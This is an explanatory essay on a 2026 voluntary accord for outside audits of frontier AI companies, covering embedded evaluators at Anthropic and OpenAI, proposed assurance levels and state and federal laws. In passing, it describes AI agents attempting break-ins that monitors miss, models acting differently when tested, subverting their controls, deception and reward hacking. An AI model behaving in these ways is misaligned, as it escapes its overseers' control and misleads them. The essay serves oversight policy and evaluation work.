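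An executive order from early June 2026 had already set up reviews by the government itself, letting developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that taking part is voluntary and that the agencies can't block a release. The detailed framework for these reviews does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the agencies test for or what would count as a bad result.

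### Hiring an auditor before writing the criteria

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed on dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
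| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap showing when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

Outsiders could easily check the December commitments if the companies name their auditors and publish their roadmaps. The last commitment is weaker, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting but didn't has arguably kept its word. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

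The order of the dates is also odd. Each company must hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An auditor that starts in early January could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The board committee could meet before it has any audit results.

The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how much evidence the auditor needs or what would count as failure. Even what the audit would cover is unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls will monitor models "around critical areas", and the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that these areas had not yet been fully defined.

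The phrase "operating as intended" is also a problem, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's AI agents run a million sessions a month, and in 100 of them an agent tries to break into a system. The company's monitor flags 90% of those sessions, as designed, but also 0.5% of the ordinary ones, so staff receive about 5,090 flags. If they have time to read 1,000 of them, picked at random, they will see about 18 of the 100 break-in attempts. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended, even though staff missed about 82 of the 100 attempts.

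A stricter criterion would cover the whole process. For example, the auditor could stage 300 harmless break-in attempts over three months, hidden among the company's ordinary sessions, and require staff to stop at least 95% of them within an hour. Two auditors with the same records would agree on the result. If staff stopped all 300, the auditor could be 95% confident that staff would miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. But real attempts might look quite different from staged ones, and the auditor would need a lot of access to the company's systems to run the test.

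### A proposal for a fuller audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that found no sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing these companies, also describes what a good audit would contain. Miles Brundage of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, led a large group of contributors. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and could benefit from the proposal.

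The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

The accord mainly deals with the first two kinds of risk. For each kind of risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper recommends that auditors look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm inside a company even if the company never releases it.

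Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, and a reader can't easily tell which ones justify more. The paper therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs).

| Level | Evidence the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the whole company, and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
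| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims it monitors every session in which its staff use AI agents. An auditor at AAL-1 might read the company's description of the monitor and test the monitor on sessions the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview engineers, read internal incident reports and draw its own sample from the logs.

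Neither method would necessarily detect sessions that were never logged. If 5% of sessions run on a separate group of computers without logging, and all the serious incidents happen there, the auditor could read every logged session and find none of them. The auditor would need other evidence, such as records of how much computing power the company used, to compare with the amount the logged sessions would have required. A company trying to deceive the auditor could falsify those records as well, which helps explain why AAL-4 is so difficult.

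The paper recommends giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and staff for interviews. Because companies have good reason to worry about leaks, it suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. With summaries, the company would not have to show its secrets to anyone, but the auditor would also have to check whether the summaries were accurate.

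Auditors would specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically once those conditions were no longer met. The benefits agency's criterion has a similar expiry rule, but a frontier developer changes its models and software so often that a finding may be out of date within days. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, from time to time, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes daily.

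Under the paper's proposal, auditors would choose their own metrics and criteria instead of just confirming that the company met its own. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

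It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The accord provides for no such body. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they are the companies that the auditors will examine.

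### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Two of the signatories have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

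METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained.

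Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is similar to a bank examiner's, but it has less authority. An examiner represents a regulator that can order the bank to make changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR can publish its objections, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on them.

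The case for placing evaluators inside a company is that some problems can't be found from outside. Evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work itself, but the argument seems sound. The government reviews under the June order could easily miss the same problems if agencies see a model only in the 30 days before release.

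### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls, whether tests can bring out the behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect a model reasoning about it.

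Transluce has a narrower job. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' alignment in the later stages of training. They will assess how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. This is a check of the tests' construct validity, which a company's own staff may find hard to judge impartially.

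| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to each assessor's agreed scope |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information |
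| Comments on the limits | METR may say whether redactions were justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic and give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true.

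They can both be right. "Employee-level access" is specific enough that an outsider could check whether the assessors received it. The accord calls only for a partnership with an independent auditor or evaluator, so almost any serious arrangement would satisfy it. If Transluce's six weeks began when it announced the pilot on 13 November, they would end on 25 December, before the deadline for hiring an auditor and more than a month before OpenAI must have its minimum standards in place.

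A limited scope has advantages. Transluce can probably give a useful answer to one narrow question in six weeks, whereas six METR researchers with access to a whole company have to decide where to look. But readers may mistake a good report on one question for approval of the entire company.

### What METR concluded, and what it couldn't show

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can achieve. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had announced the employee-like access only five days earlier, so most of the work on the review presumably predates it.

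Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it based that mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's conclusion depends on limited capabilities, so it becomes weaker with every more capable model, whereas good safeguards might also work on the next one. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A safety margin based on limited capabilities that would have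 lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at the new one.

METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which weakens the finding a good deal. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks before an assessment that there is a 20% chance the risk is high. If assessors report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" result should reduce that 20% only to about 16%. If they missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would reduce it to under 3%. Nobody knows the real error rates. An auditor could estimate them by giving the assessors deliberately unsafe models and counting how many they noticed, although such models might be easier to recognise than naturally misaligned ones.

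Outsiders can't check much of this. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without an outside reviewer, readers would not have known that the public version gave too favourable an impression. For the November assessment, METR had internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion and its opinion that an August risk report had understated the acceleration.

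Anthropic's reason for the redactions is understandable, since speeding up its competitors could make AI more dangerous. But the public can't check METR's estimate. A second evaluator with the same access could do so without publishing secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full reports while everyone else gets a redacted version.

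### Who should be allowed to audit

The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

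Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. Those reviews contain several findings unfavourable to Anthropic, so the social ties evidently didn't stop METR from criticising it. The ties might still affect smaller decisions, such as which problems to investigate first. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement.

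Some other critics sell audits, including Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that offers accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' work.

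Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms could gain from such rules, particularly if the rules required the kind of accreditation that established audit firms already have. A strict requirement might shut out small research groups like METR, which know much more about frontier models than most auditors do, while a loose one might admit firms that are good at checking access rights and meeting minutes but can't tell whether a model is hiding something. Desai concedes that neither technical skill nor assurance experience is enough to assess every part of an AI system, so teams that combine the two would make sense. In one attempt at this, the American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC have announced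 an offering that pairs a standard examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

The accord's text supports the criticism, despite the commercial interest behind it. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest. British certifiers of AI management systems must follow detailed rules on both, although they assess much less dangerous things.

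Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center doubts that self-policing can work. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The courts may get involved before Congress does. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and a judge could order it to hand over evidence that a voluntary auditor might never see.

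### The case for starting without a law

The best argument for starting with a voluntary system is speed. Anthropic announced METR's access 16 days after signing the accord. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but most of the standards its auditors need still don't exist.

Nobody knows yet which kinds of access and evidence work best. A law drafted a few years ago would probably have concentrated on testing finished models, and developers might now be paying for tests that could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI use different arrangements, so legislators will be able to compare them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily.

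Trump's argument is the weakest of these, since METR has examined Anthropic's models and found things the public didn't know. The argument from experience is more convincing, but it works only if the audit results become public, because otherwise legislators might learn almost nothing from them, even if the companies learned a lot.

Voluntary audits also depend on developers' goodwill. A developer that takes safety seriously may welcome an evaluator, but a careless one, which needs the audit more, can choose a lenient auditor or a very narrow scope. Even a willing company may change its mind. Altman's pledge of employee-level access became a more limited pilot within two months. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release to deal with an auditor's findings may lose customers to one that doesn't.

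The government could improve the accord without a new law. It could ask the companies to publish their auditors' names and contracts and the scope of each audit, and to report which findings they had fixed. It could also make a proper audit a condition of federal contracts, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. Several of the signatories sell AI to the government, so they would have a strong reason to comply.

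### State laws and federal bills

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

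As passed, SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. Anyone can easily check whether a company has published these statements, but a company could comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

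The law may still give the accord some force. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework that an independent auditor will test its controls every six months, California's attorney general could take it to court for skipping a test. The company could avoid this by keeping the promise vague or changing the framework, although it would have to publish any material change, and its reasons for making it, within 30 days.

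New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Duball notes that state legislatures have otherwise focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than any of these. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a system, and would fine those that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. The reviewers would work for the government, so developers couldn't choose them. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

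Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are sponsoring a broader bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, which was still a draft in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that month. By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation, according to Duball, and Trump still opposed it. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The companies' auditors should have started work by then.
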